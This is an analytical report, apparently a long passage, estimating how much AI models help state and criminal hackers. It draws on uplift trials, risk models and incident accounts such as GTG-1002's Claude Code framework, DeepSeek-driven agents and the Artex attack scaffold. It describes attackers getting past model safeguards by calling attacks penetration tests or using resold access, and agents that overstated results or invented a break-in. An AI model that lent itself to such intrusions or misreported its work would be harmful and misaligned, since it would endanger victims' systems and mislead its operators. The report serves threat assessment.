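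An expert could fix some of the problems that made the weaker models fail. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model barely used its tools and then made up an explanation, which a supervisor would notice quickly. Doria and colleagues also tried giving the models the whole program in readable form, so they did not have to explore it with tools. Gemma's score on the first program rose from 3.2 to 6.8, as good as the best humans. On average, the open-weight models gained 2.7 points on that program and 1.4 on the other, while the three closed models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) did not improve significantly as a group. A state's specialists could prepare a target's code this way once and then let a cheap model read it.

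### Ceilings and tests without people

Some of these results reflect the difficulty of the test as much as the effect of AI. When people or models already score close to the maximum, the test cannot measure much further improvement, which is called a ceiling effect. A team that solves 30 of 36 challenges without AI can increase its score by a fifth at most, while a team that solves three can multiply its score by up to 12. This partly explains why the advantage shrank among NeuroGrid's best teams. Speed has no such limit, and those teams' advantage in speed grew. Two of the three closed models in Doria's study also had little room to improve on the first program, where they already scored at least 6.6 out of seven.

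RAND's first trial had the opposite problem. Almost everyone failed, so the trial could not detect help that would have let a more skilled person finish. An expert who could do nine tenths of a hard chain of steps alone might need AI only for the rest, but a novice with the same help would still fail.

Tests of models working alone have a related weakness. Irregular argues that they emphasise complete attacks and hide progress on the difficult steps that used to require a specialist. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* reports that only one of 18 models could carry out a whole attack, but many of the others could find flaws, write exploits or gain access. Booz Allen, an American contractor that argues for more investment in AI for hacking, warns that these partial abilities already reduce the time and expertise an attack takes.

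How much an expert adds depends on where the model is weak. In the earlier example of a five-stage intrusion, a model with one weak stage succeeds less than 7 percent of the time, and a stronger model without that weakness succeeds about 59 percent of the time. If a specialist takes over the weak stage and does it as well as the stronger model would, the weaker model and the specialist together also succeed about 59 percent of the time. A test without people would not show this improvement.

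A model's weakness may also be spread across many steps. A model that has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps completes all of them about 19 percent of the time. A specialist who makes one step certain raises this to only about 20 percent. To help much more, people would have to watch the model throughout and correct its mistakes, which would take far more of their time.

Irregular concluded that Kimi K3 is not reliable enough to sustain a long operation, which suggests the second kind of weakness. Failure to finish a browser exploit may be closer to the first kind. Experts could therefore make up for a weaker model with little effort in exploit writing, but would need more for a long operation inside a network. The trials support the idea that people and models have different weaknesses, but they did not measure how well an elite team can make up for those of a particular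 model.

### Estimates for state attackers

No trials have measured how much AI helps state operators, so researchers have tried to estimate it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios, from invoice fraud by an amateur (OC1) to espionage by a top state unit (OC5). They calculated the yearly damage in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. They estimated how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI of late 2025, or to a later model that could solve the hardest tasks on two hacking tests.

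With the AI of 2025, the expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, including the two at OC4, where a state team sabotages electricity companies. The expected damage fell in the OC5 scenario, where a state's best unit steals designs from a weapons manufacturer. All four factors fell slightly there, and because they are multiplied together, a 10 percent fall in each would reduce the total by about a third. The explanation given was that AI tools would cause friction and sometimes mislead people who already work at a very high level, which resembles what happened to some of the experts in the reverse-engineering study.

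These estimates are weak evidence because they came from an AI model, not from state operators or other human experts. For OC4 and OC5, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Nine human experts made their own estimates, but only for ransomware attacks on small companies at OC3. They expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts were equally cautious about states, the OC4 and OC5 figures are too low.

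Murray and colleagues also think part of the fall at OC5 is an artefact of the method. Their model calculates the average of some quantities as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. A range from 1 to 10 with a most likely value of 2 has an average of about 3.2. If the simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 2 but narrows the range to 1 to 3, the average drops to 2. The estimated damage then falls by more than a third, even though nobody has said AI makes the attackers worse. The simulated experts often narrowed their ranges this way.

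Murray and colleagues' 2025 model is also out of date. It was based on AI that could solve about half of the Cybench challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 94 percent of them in 2026, so their scenario with more capable AI is now closer to reality. In that scenario, the simulated experts expected real help with sophisticated exploits at OC4, but almost no further change in the OC5 team's chance of success. This is plausible because people who can already do nearly everything have less to gain, but it is still a language model's guess, and such teams do not discuss their work.

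Some of the human experts who discussed ransomware gangs doubted that a model would help skilled attackers move through a network better than people already can. They also noted that trial and error sets off alarms, so weaker gangs might gain more from AI than better ones. By the same reasoning, a careful state team would use AI less freely on the live network than in its offline work.

### How far the participants were from state operators

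None of these trials tested anything like an OC4 team, which has 100 people and a year for one operation. RAND's participants had eight hours. The experts in the reverse-engineering study worked alone and spent little more than an hour on each program. Some came from well-known security companies, but others were university researchers or students, and all had rated their own expertise. NeuroGrid's best teams may include people as skilled as some state hackers, but Hack The Box does not describe their backgrounds.

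The participants in other studies of people working with AI are even less like elite state hackers. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), 34 of the 41 participants were undergraduates, 17 had never entered a hacking contest, and only three counted as experts.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) is the closest comparison with professionals on a real network. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for ways into a university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents were good at searching systematically and attacking many machines at once, and some versions of the researchers' own agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the agents reported more flaws that weren't real and struggled with graphical interfaces. A skilled person could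 take over in both cases, but the study compared people with agents and did not measure what they could do together.

State operators may gain less from AI than any participant in these trials did, because they already have the skills and have colleagues to ask. Or they may gain more, because they can recognise a false lead, know which tasks to hand over and have enough work to keep thousands of agents busy. The NeuroGrid results on speed suggest they may gain more, while the reverse-engineering study, which used older models, suggests they may gain less.

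### Evidence from criminals

Criminals' own discussions offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers from Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde searched a database of more than 100 million cybercrime forum posts for discussions of AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* (2026), most of these criminals struggled to use AI in their work. Coding assistants mainly helped people who were already skilled, because using them well still took a lot of knowledge. The major chatbots' safeguards also held many of the criminals back.

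This is compatible with the trials in which novices gained most, because those trials gave novices a defined task and a working AI tool. A criminal has to choose a target, set up the tool, get past its safeguards and turn access into money, and a novice can fail at any of these. Criminals also already automate much of their work with tools they buy from others, so an AI that writes code adds little for them.

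The forum posts may also be out of date. Most predate agents like the one in RAND's retest, and RAND considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can already attack many systems that lack the latest fixes, or will be able to very soon. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Google had found criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly using AI to automate their attacks and run more of them. In June, Anthropic questioned whether technical sophistication is still a good guide to how dangerous an attacker is, after analysing 832 accounts in a study of AI-enabled attacks.

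Forums reveal little about state operators, who have no reason to discuss their methods there. AI companies can observe these operators only while they use models that run on the companies' servers. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that companies may see less as sophisticated attackers stop using such models. A state team that makes the most of a weaker open-weight model on its own machines is therefore the kind of attacker outsiders are least likely to observe.

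## Chinese-linked campaigns run with Claude and with DeepSeek

Real intrusions involve live networks and, in some cases, state operators, though they lack the controls of a trial. Researchers have described several recent campaigns by Chinese or Chinese-speaking hackers in enough detail to compare the models, the people and the results. Some used Anthropic's Claude, while others relied mainly on DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro trailed the best American models in the official tests.

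### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into about 15 percent of its targets.

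GTG-1002 built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to many copies of Claude and recorded what each had found, so that work could resume days later. Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, while the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

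People kept the decisions that were hardest to reverse. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Most of these came just before a step that a defender might notice, so the group used its people where a failed attempt would harm the campaign most.

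The operators also had to check Claude's results because it often overstated them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as an important discovery. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* interprets the campaign as the work of a skilled team that used a model and a custom framework to get more done, rather than a model running a campaign by itself. Experts inside and outside Anthropic said much the same in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

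Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025 that, by a preliminary estimate, Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. This roughly fits the division of labour, since someone who does only 10 to 20 percent of each job can complete five to ten times as many. But the estimate assumes that a human team would have done the same tasks. Claude sent several requests per second at its peak, and an experienced hacker might have reached the same result with far fewer. The estimate also measures labour, not skill. Graham told Congress that most of the attempted intrusions failed and that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques.

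According to Anthropic, GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software, and its custom work consisted of connecting that software to Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the group with the other accounts in Anthropic's study of 832 banned users. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, although it used only 30 attack techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. It stood out because its scaffold linked those techniques into a whole operation. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used a model to move through a victim's network.

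This is good evidence that tooling matters, but no one has run a weaker model in GTG-1002's framework, so it is unclear how much of the result depended on Claude.

Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham cited the group's choice of targets, the network it used to hide its location, and its working hours, which followed the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and public holidays. Anthropic's public report contains no technical data that outsiders could use to check the attribution.

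### A lab's own model in the attackers' hands

A state team does not necessarily have a weaker model than the lab, although the objection starts from that premise. GTG-1002 used Claude even though Anthropic does not offer it to Chinese-controlled companies. A state team with covert access to a lab's best public model has no model gap to make up, apart from the effect of the safeguards and any newer model the lab has not released.

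Such access has since become a business. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts and criminals who steal and sell customers' access keys. Anthropic also found at least one experienced state group among the users, which it calls GTG-20006. Its attribution matches public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The group used Claude throughout operations against Ukrainian and other European governments. Its agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt any detected malware until the products no longer caught it.

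Another group, GTG-10007, used Claude for the offline work in which a strong model should help most. Anthropic says the group's members are Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, and identified two as undergraduates. They had Claude search for flaws around the clock. It found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the operators confirmed in their own laboratory. Another automated search, of network appliances, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

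Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The hackers in its 2026 report all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, but as far as is publicly known, a lab that defends itself with a Mythos-class model still has a better model than these attackers.

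An attacker who uses a lab's model lets the lab see the operation. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of its first confirmed attack and banned its accounts over the next ten days. A standard operation by a leading state agency can last a year on RAND's scale. Anyone who used Claude to plan the theft of Anthropic's weights would be sending the plan to Anthropic. They could use another company's model, but Anthropic has agreements with other leading labs to share information about threats. For an operation that has to stay secret for months, a weaker model on the team's own machines may be more useful than a better one whose maker can monitor its use and cut off access.

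### DeepSeek inside Claude Code

The security company Hunt.io found a campaign of this mixed kind in June 2026. While tracing servers linked to known malware, its researchers found a folder that anyone on the internet could open, containing 2,431 files, including stolen source code, attack scripts, notes in simplified Chinese and logs from AI sessions. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes the files.

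The operators used DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan attacks, write scripts and make decisions, and Claude Code to run commands, keep sessions going and work on several tasks at once. Hunt.io calls this a two-model arrangement, but Claude Code is a scaffold that users can connect to other companies' models, so the operators may not have used a Claude model. If so, an attacker with a weaker model does not have to build a good general scaffold, because a leading lab already supplies one.

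Hunt.io found evidence of successful attacks on four organisations in the three main target countries.

| Country | Organisation | Weakness | What the operators got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | A government administrative system | A website flaw that let outsiders send commands to the database | Administrator access, and employees' names, positions and national ID numbers |
| Afghanistan | A government site for citizens' complaints | Secret keys in its source code, combined with a weakness in its web framework | The source code, database passwords and access to the complaints |
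| Taiwan | A chemical company | The same type of database flaw as in Thailand | Source code and database information |
| Taiwan | A maker of telecoms equipment | Access keys left in public web files | Access to accounts on its cloud services |

The operators also extracted administrator account data from a large payment company. They scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries. They surveyed eight other Taiwanese companies but did nothing further to them. In the United States, they scanned two NASA machines and prepared fake web pages for two local government bodies, but Hunt.io found no intrusion there.

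None of the four organisations seems to have been a hard target. Leaked keys and database flaws are among the best-known weaknesses on the web, and the operators attacked the Thai site with a free tool that exploits database flaws automatically. In Afghanistan, however, they wrote their own exploit for the site's software version. The recovered logs also show the models revising exploits after failed attempts. But the AI sessions that Hunt.io dated ran only from 8 to 12 June, and the Thai intrusion appears to have lasted much longer, so the model may have had little to do with the first break-in. Hunt.io does not estimate how much of the work people did.

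The link to the Chinese state is weaker than for GTG-1002. Hunt.io says the language, the servers in Hong Kong and the choice of targets are consistent with attackers based in China, but it does not name a group. Deepwatch, another security company, went further than Hunt.io in its summary of the case, attributing it "with high confidence" to suspected state-sponsored operators.

In *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), Hunt.io describes a separate campaign that used SecFlow, a framework that divides an attack among specialised agents and can run them on Claude, DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. The operator could switch models easily because the written instructions stayed the same for all three. This fits the claim that a state can build its tools once and keep them as models change, although Hunt.io does not compare how well the three models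 performed.

SecFlow also spread errors. One agent claimed without evidence that it had broken into a server, and the framework passed the claim to later agents. More than 27 tests then failed, but the agents kept receiving tasks that assumed the break-in had worked. GTG-1002's operators had avoided this by checking results before they approved the next step. The SecFlow operator still broke into several organisations through exposed services, unpatched software and stolen passwords. The most serious intrusion was at the government of Beijing's Fengtai district, where the operator took 822 account records and some health documents. A Chinese state team would have little obvious reason to steal these, so the operator may well have been working alone or for someone else.

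Even the label "DeepSeek" may be misleading, because Anthropic found that DeepSeek had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude Opus and returned Claude's answers as its own. DeepSeek selected these requests from customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code. Anthropic attributes more than 12 million exchanges over 14 days in July 2026 to DeepSeek's effort to copy Claude's abilities. Hunt.io's case dates from June, and there is no evidence that DeepSeek redirected those operators' requests. But unless the operators ran V4-Pro on their own machines, its name in a log does not prove that it wrote every answer.

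### An agent that found no way in

The clearest record of a DeepSeek model attacking by itself comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 obtained the files of a Chinese-speaking man in Zhuhai, China, who describes himself as a security researcher. He ran DeepSeek in an open-source scaffold called Hermes Agent and sent it instructions through Telegram. Unit 42 considers him an opportunist and does not link him to the state.

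In a session on 7 May 2026, DeepSeek began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, found 84 Langflow servers on the internet and identified one that ran a vulnerable version. The exploit failed because it required settings that this server did not have. DeepSeek then dropped Langflow and looked for something better. Unit 42 found no further instruction telling it to do so.

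DeepSeek compared ten families of software by how many servers ran them and how popular their exploits were on the code-sharing site GitHub. It chose n8n, which businesses use to automate routine tasks and which had about 25,000 exposed servers in China. DeepSeek sampled about 100 of these, checked around 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. The exploit also needed a web form that accepted files without a login, but the forms DeepSeek found all required one. It scanned more than 50 further servers without finding an open form, and the recovered session ends there.

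The man got further with attacks he ran himself, using ordinary scripts and scanners. He took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment and ran commands on 11 servers that used Marimo, a programming tool. In total he attacked more than 460 targets. All the impact Unit 42 confirmed came from this manual work.

The man and the model attempted different tasks, so his success is weaker evidence than it seems that a person still did what the model could not. He used different flaws against different targets, and the Citrix and Marimo flaws may have been easier to exploit. He may also have had AI help with the "manual" work. He had given OpenAI's Codex full access to his exploit-development folders, which Unit 42 notes match his successful campaigns, but the chat logs are missing. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and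 that it had disabled an account it believes was his.

Unit 42 considers DeepSeek's failure a narrow one, because servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. A stronger model with the same exploits would also have failed against these servers. But it might have checked what the n8n exploit required before choosing n8n, whereas DeepSeek checked afterwards. An experienced hacker would probably have checked first too, and could have corrected the plan quickly. The objection depends on this kind of expert help, which this operator does not seem to have given.

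The agent also exposed its owner when he asked it to start a file server. It shared his whole home directory with the internet instead of a separate folder, so anyone could read his passwords for AI services, his target lists and the session logs. He had otherwise been fairly careful, emptying folders after use and hiding his connections. A state agency might have tighter rules, but one such mistake could reveal an operation that hundreds of people had kept secret.

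### Twice as many attacks

The Taiwanese research company TeamT5 provides the best evidence about groups with known ties to the Chinese state. It found that these groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI to do routine tasks and write malware, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, but it says Chinese hackers generally prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful, is cheap to run and has weak safeguards.

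TeamT5 bases this partly on scripts and logs from the hackers' own operations. The group Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits, and Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's web domains. Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) also found China-aligned groups using AI to improve exploits and build malware in the first half of 2026.

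Some state-linked hackers still turned to American models for particular jobs. According to TeamT5, a group called Slime22 used Claude Code to move through the network of a Taiwanese technology company that it had already breached. CyCraft, another security company, found that a Chinese seller of hacking tools asked ChatGPT for help during an attack on a Western think tank. The seller was working on software to decrypt an employee's stored Signal messages. It had about ten employees and sold to at least four hacking groups. The activity of one of those groups overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. Mixing models lets a group use DeepSeek for most of its work and save the better model for the hard parts.

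The number of attacks is weak evidence of whether AI helps against a well-defended target. Suppose a group attacks 100 organisations a year and gets into ten. If it attacks 200 that are equally easy, it will get into about 20, but the extra attacks do not by themselves change its chance of getting into a particular AI lab. The extra targets may also be easier than the old ones. Anthropic argues that cheap AI labour makes it worthwhile to attack targets that previously did not justify the effort, which would raise the number of attacks without making the attackers any better.

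The news report also gives the figure without a count of attacks, success rates or dates for the comparison. TeamT5 can count only the attacks it learns about, so if AI made the groups easier to notice, its count would have risen even with no increase in attacks. The groups may also have grown for reasons unrelated to AI, such as new contracts or orders from the government.

A model that takes over scanning and routine coding could still help a state indirectly, by giving experts more time for difficult targets. Five specialists who spend 60 percent of their time on routine work have the equivalent of two people for everything else. If AI halves the routine work, they have the equivalent of three and a half. This benefit does not require the best model, since DeepSeek is good enough for mapping domains. It would not appear in a count of attacks, because a specialist might spend the extra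 months on a single target.

TeamT5 had not recorded any attacks using the more powerful Kimi K3, which its researchers believe costs too much for these hackers to run. A top state agency could easily afford it, so the groups TeamT5 follows seem to have much smaller budgets than RAND assumes for leading state operations. Their use of DeepSeek is therefore a poor guide to what such an agency could do with the best Chinese model and unlimited computing power.

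### Four campaigns side by side

| | GTG-1002 | Hunt.io's June case | Unit 42's operator | TeamT5's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Mostly DeepSeek, sometimes Claude |
| State link | High confidence, according to Anthropic | Consistent with China-based attackers | None shown | State-affiliated |
| People's role | Chose targets, approved main steps, checked results | Unclear | Gave the agent a task; ran other attacks by hand | Experienced hackers who delegated routine work |
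| Tools | Custom framework, open-source hacking tools | Claude Code, public tools, some custom exploits and malware | Open-source scaffold, public exploits | Varied by group |
| Targets | Large companies and government agencies | Mostly poorly secured websites | Any vulnerable server | Not described in general |
| Result | A handful of intrusions out of about 30 | Four organisations and one payment company's account data | None by the agent; 14 by hand | More than twice as many attacks |

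The campaign with Claude had the most impressive targets. Anthropic says that GTG-1002 gained access to major technology companies and government agencies, while the agent in Zhuhai did not get into any systems. This difference can't be attributed to the model, because GTG-1002 also had more people, more money and a better framework. Anthropic also does not name the victims or describe their defences, and even a large company can have a badly protected part of its network.

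DeepSeek was also not clearly the weaker model in absolute terms. GTG-1002 was active before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which V4-Pro later matched on UK AISI's short tasks. The model in Hunt.io's case was therefore probably at least as good on single tasks as the one GTG-1002 used nine months earlier. It may still have been worse over a long operation, since it fell short of Sonnet 4.5 on the range. A state team with V4-Pro and a framework like GTG-1002's could plausibly have repeated the 2025 campaign in 2026 if the targets had not improved their defences. But by then a lab would have been defending itself with a much better model than it had in 2025.

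The campaigns show that attackers can get into many organisations without the newest model. Nearly all the intrusions with known causes relied on old flaws, leaked keys or stolen passwords. This supports the small-margin version of the claim for poorly defended targets, where a better model would have helped little. Attackers would have to find new flaws and work unnoticed for months to break into an AI lab that has removed such weaknesses, and none of these cases shows anyone doing that with DeepSeek.

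### Operators who get caught

Most of this evidence exists because someone made a mistake. Hunt.io found open folders in both of its cases, and the operator Unit 42 studied revealed himself through his own agent. The seller of hacking tools left thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. CloudSEK found another Chinese-speaking operator, who was after money, because he had left his home folder open to the internet.

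Careful operators are much less likely to appear in such a collection. If careless and careful operators were equally common, and researchers found 20 percent of the careless ones each year but only 1 percent of the careful ones, about 95 percent of the operators they found would be careless. Operators who leave their folders open probably also make more mistakes during attacks, so the known cases probably understate what a disciplined team can achieve with the same model.

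The reports can also make AI-assisted attackers look more effective than they are. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and security companies have little reason to publish an attack that went nowhere. Even files that look complete can mislead in either direction. The operator Unit 42 investigated had deleted a list of machines he attacked in bulk, so he may have had more victims than anyone confirmed.

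GTG-1002 was different because Anthropic caught it by monitoring its own service. Neither that method nor a search for open folders would reveal a team that ran DeepSeek on private machines and deleted its logs. Only the victims might notice, and they would see the commands on their network but not the model that generated them. Such a team might already have used a weaker model to break into a well-defended company without the public knowing, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that it can't be done.

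## The Artex tool and the breaches of US government systems

Artex is a scaffold for hacking that anyone could download for free in the summer of 2026. By late November, Microsoft had found six groups using it, including several linked to the Chinese and North Korean states. American officials also suspected hackers tied to China of using it against systems of the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Artex contains no AI model, so users connect one of their choice, most often a cheap Chinese one. Its record therefore gives some idea of what a tool can add to a weaker model.

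### A testing tool and its copies

A developer called Autumn-27 published Artex on GitHub on 26 July. The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The developer's stated purpose was research and penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and Artex divides the work among several agents, which can go from reconnaissance to data theft with little further instruction.

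Attackers were using Artex by August. They took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. On 8 October Li withdrew the code, denied responsibility for the attacks and announced that Artex would become closed source.

By then other people had copies. The security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified versions. There is also a commercial edition, Artex Pro. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles open to the internet, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is much higher. One packaged copy, which users downloaded about 9,000 times, had a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. A state team that adopts such a tool therefore has to check the code first, which is easy for an agency with its own programmers.

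### The models its users chose

The FBI issued alert FLASH-20261113-001 about Artex on 13 November. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that Artex can use. In the installations that researchers traced to attackers, Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes their popularity to their balance of ability and low cost, and to the lack of visible safeguards when a user describes an attack as a penetration test.

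Flash is DeepSeek's cheaper line. The FBI does not specify the version, but V4 Flash trailed GPT-5.5 on contest problems even with a larger budget. Many Artex users therefore broke into organisations without using even the best Chinese model.

A better model might still have helped. The FBI describes how often attackers chose each model, but not how often each one succeeded. Users who cared about price and refusals may have accepted a lower success rate because they had plenty of other targets. The FBI also does not break the choices down by group, so the state hackers may have connected a better model.

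### Under three hours to privileged access

The hacking group Storm-0940 can be roughly compared before and after it adopted Artex. Microsoft, which named the group, considers it aligned with the Chinese government and has traced its activity back to 2021. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the group usually tried common passwords on many accounts or exploited internet-facing applications. It then kept its access by adding its own credentials to applications in the victim's cloud. By September 2026 it was using Artex to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations, and the main change was the speed of its attacks.

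Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that in several attacks, Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours, a figure the FBI later repeated. The figure covers only some of the group's successful attacks and is not an average. The size of the speed-up is hard to judge without times for the group's earlier attacks. The group also added a model and a scaffold together, so the change reflects both.

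In its best-known operation, Storm-0940 targeted customers of a supplier, ConnectWise. ConnectWise sells a service that backs up Microsoft 365 data, so its customers had given the backup application standing access to their accounts. The group took over several of ConnectWise's application identities and used Artex to try signing in with them to one customer after another, making up to 2,900 attempts a minute.

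Accounts of the result differ. The FBI's original alert says the compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Six days later, Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted the alert, but this version says the compromise led to attempted sign-ins at that many customers. The second version fits better with Microsoft's statement, in Greig (2026), *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, that most of the targeting failed. But Microsoft also says the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations".

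Much of the speed was wasted because nearly 98 percent of the activity was lockouts, in which the account had already stopped accepting attempts. The more than 111,000 failed sign-ins on 11 October alone would take about 38 minutes at the peak rate. A careful human would have stopped after the first few lockouts. In an earlier test on a practice network, a scaffold had prevented models from locking accounts, so this kind of noise comes from how people build and set up the tool as well as from the model.

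In November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that used Artex to speed up their existing work. Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese state groups, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. The other two are Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. Storm-3358 is motivated by money and began to target financial companies in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

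Salt Typhoon matters most here because it is clearly skilled. American agencies believe it broke into at least nine telecoms companies in 2024, long before Artex existed. According to Greig's report *Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft says that Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon have added Artex to their tools for "network reconnaissance, credential attacks, and web application exploitation". Even a team this skilled evidently finds a free scaffold useful. But the three-hour figure comes from Storm-0940's attacks, so it doesn't show how well Salt Typhoon does with Artex against a difficult target.

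### The breaches in Washington

On 20 November the US Agriculture Department confirmed that a cyber threat had forced its farm payment applications offline. The same day, CNN reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of its National Crime Information Center, a nationwide police database. On 24 November The New York Times reported that the CIA and at least two other spy agencies had found a breach in a system that analyses public and commercial data. Investigators suspected China at that point but had not confirmed its involvement, according to The Straits Times' reprint of the story, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026).

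By 4 December the officials had become more confident, and told The New York Times that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several of the recent breaches. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Times article, reports that some officials and experts thought it likely that China-linked hackers had also hit the FBI database and the Agriculture Department using Artex.

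| System | What the agency has confirmed | What unnamed officials believe | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-analysis system used by the CIA and others | An intrusion into an unclassified system | China-linked hackers most likely broke in with Artex | How they got in and how much the exposed data matters |
| FBI's National Crime Information Center | Nothing publicly | China-linked hackers with Artex are the likely culprits | How far the intruders got |
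| Agriculture Department's payment systems | A cyber threat forced the applications offline | China-linked hackers with Artex are the likely culprits | How far the intruders got |

The case for Chinese involvement is circumstantial. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of AI breach of CIA, FBI and USDA* (2026) reports that officials cited the use of Artex, other forensic details and the choice of targets. The use of Artex alone doesn't identify the hackers, since North Koreans and criminals use it too. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, found that activity on a server the hackers seemed to be renting matched the Chinese working day, but many other people keep the same hours.

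The officials also did not say whether the hackers worked for China's Ministry of State Security, its military or a contractor. No American agency has publicly blamed China, and the Chinese embassy rejected the accusation as a smear. Early accounts deserve caution because, in August, the Justice Department had to correct an announcement about a Chinese contractor to make clear that the contractor's tools had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but not breached them.

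Outlets also disagree about whether the hackers reached classified systems. The headline of The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* says they did, but the Reuters article below it says only that the networks were "sensitive". According to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), a CIA official contradicted the headline's claim, saying that the disruption was to an unclassified network and affected no classified systems. An official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also ruled out any disruption to classified systems. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, separately confirmed that the system was unclassified. Both agencies have an interest in playing down a breach, but nobody with direct knowledge has contradicted them.

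### What a breach at the CIA proves

The CIA target may have been easier to breach than people would expect. Artex typically tries many exploits for known flaws that the owners have not patched, and Microsoft says it introduces no new attack techniques. The FBI lists several ways in, including weak administrator passwords, passwords left in the code of web pages, and pages that required no login. It also says Artex works best against systems that get less attention than an organisation's main ones, such as supplier portals, employee applications and old services still running.

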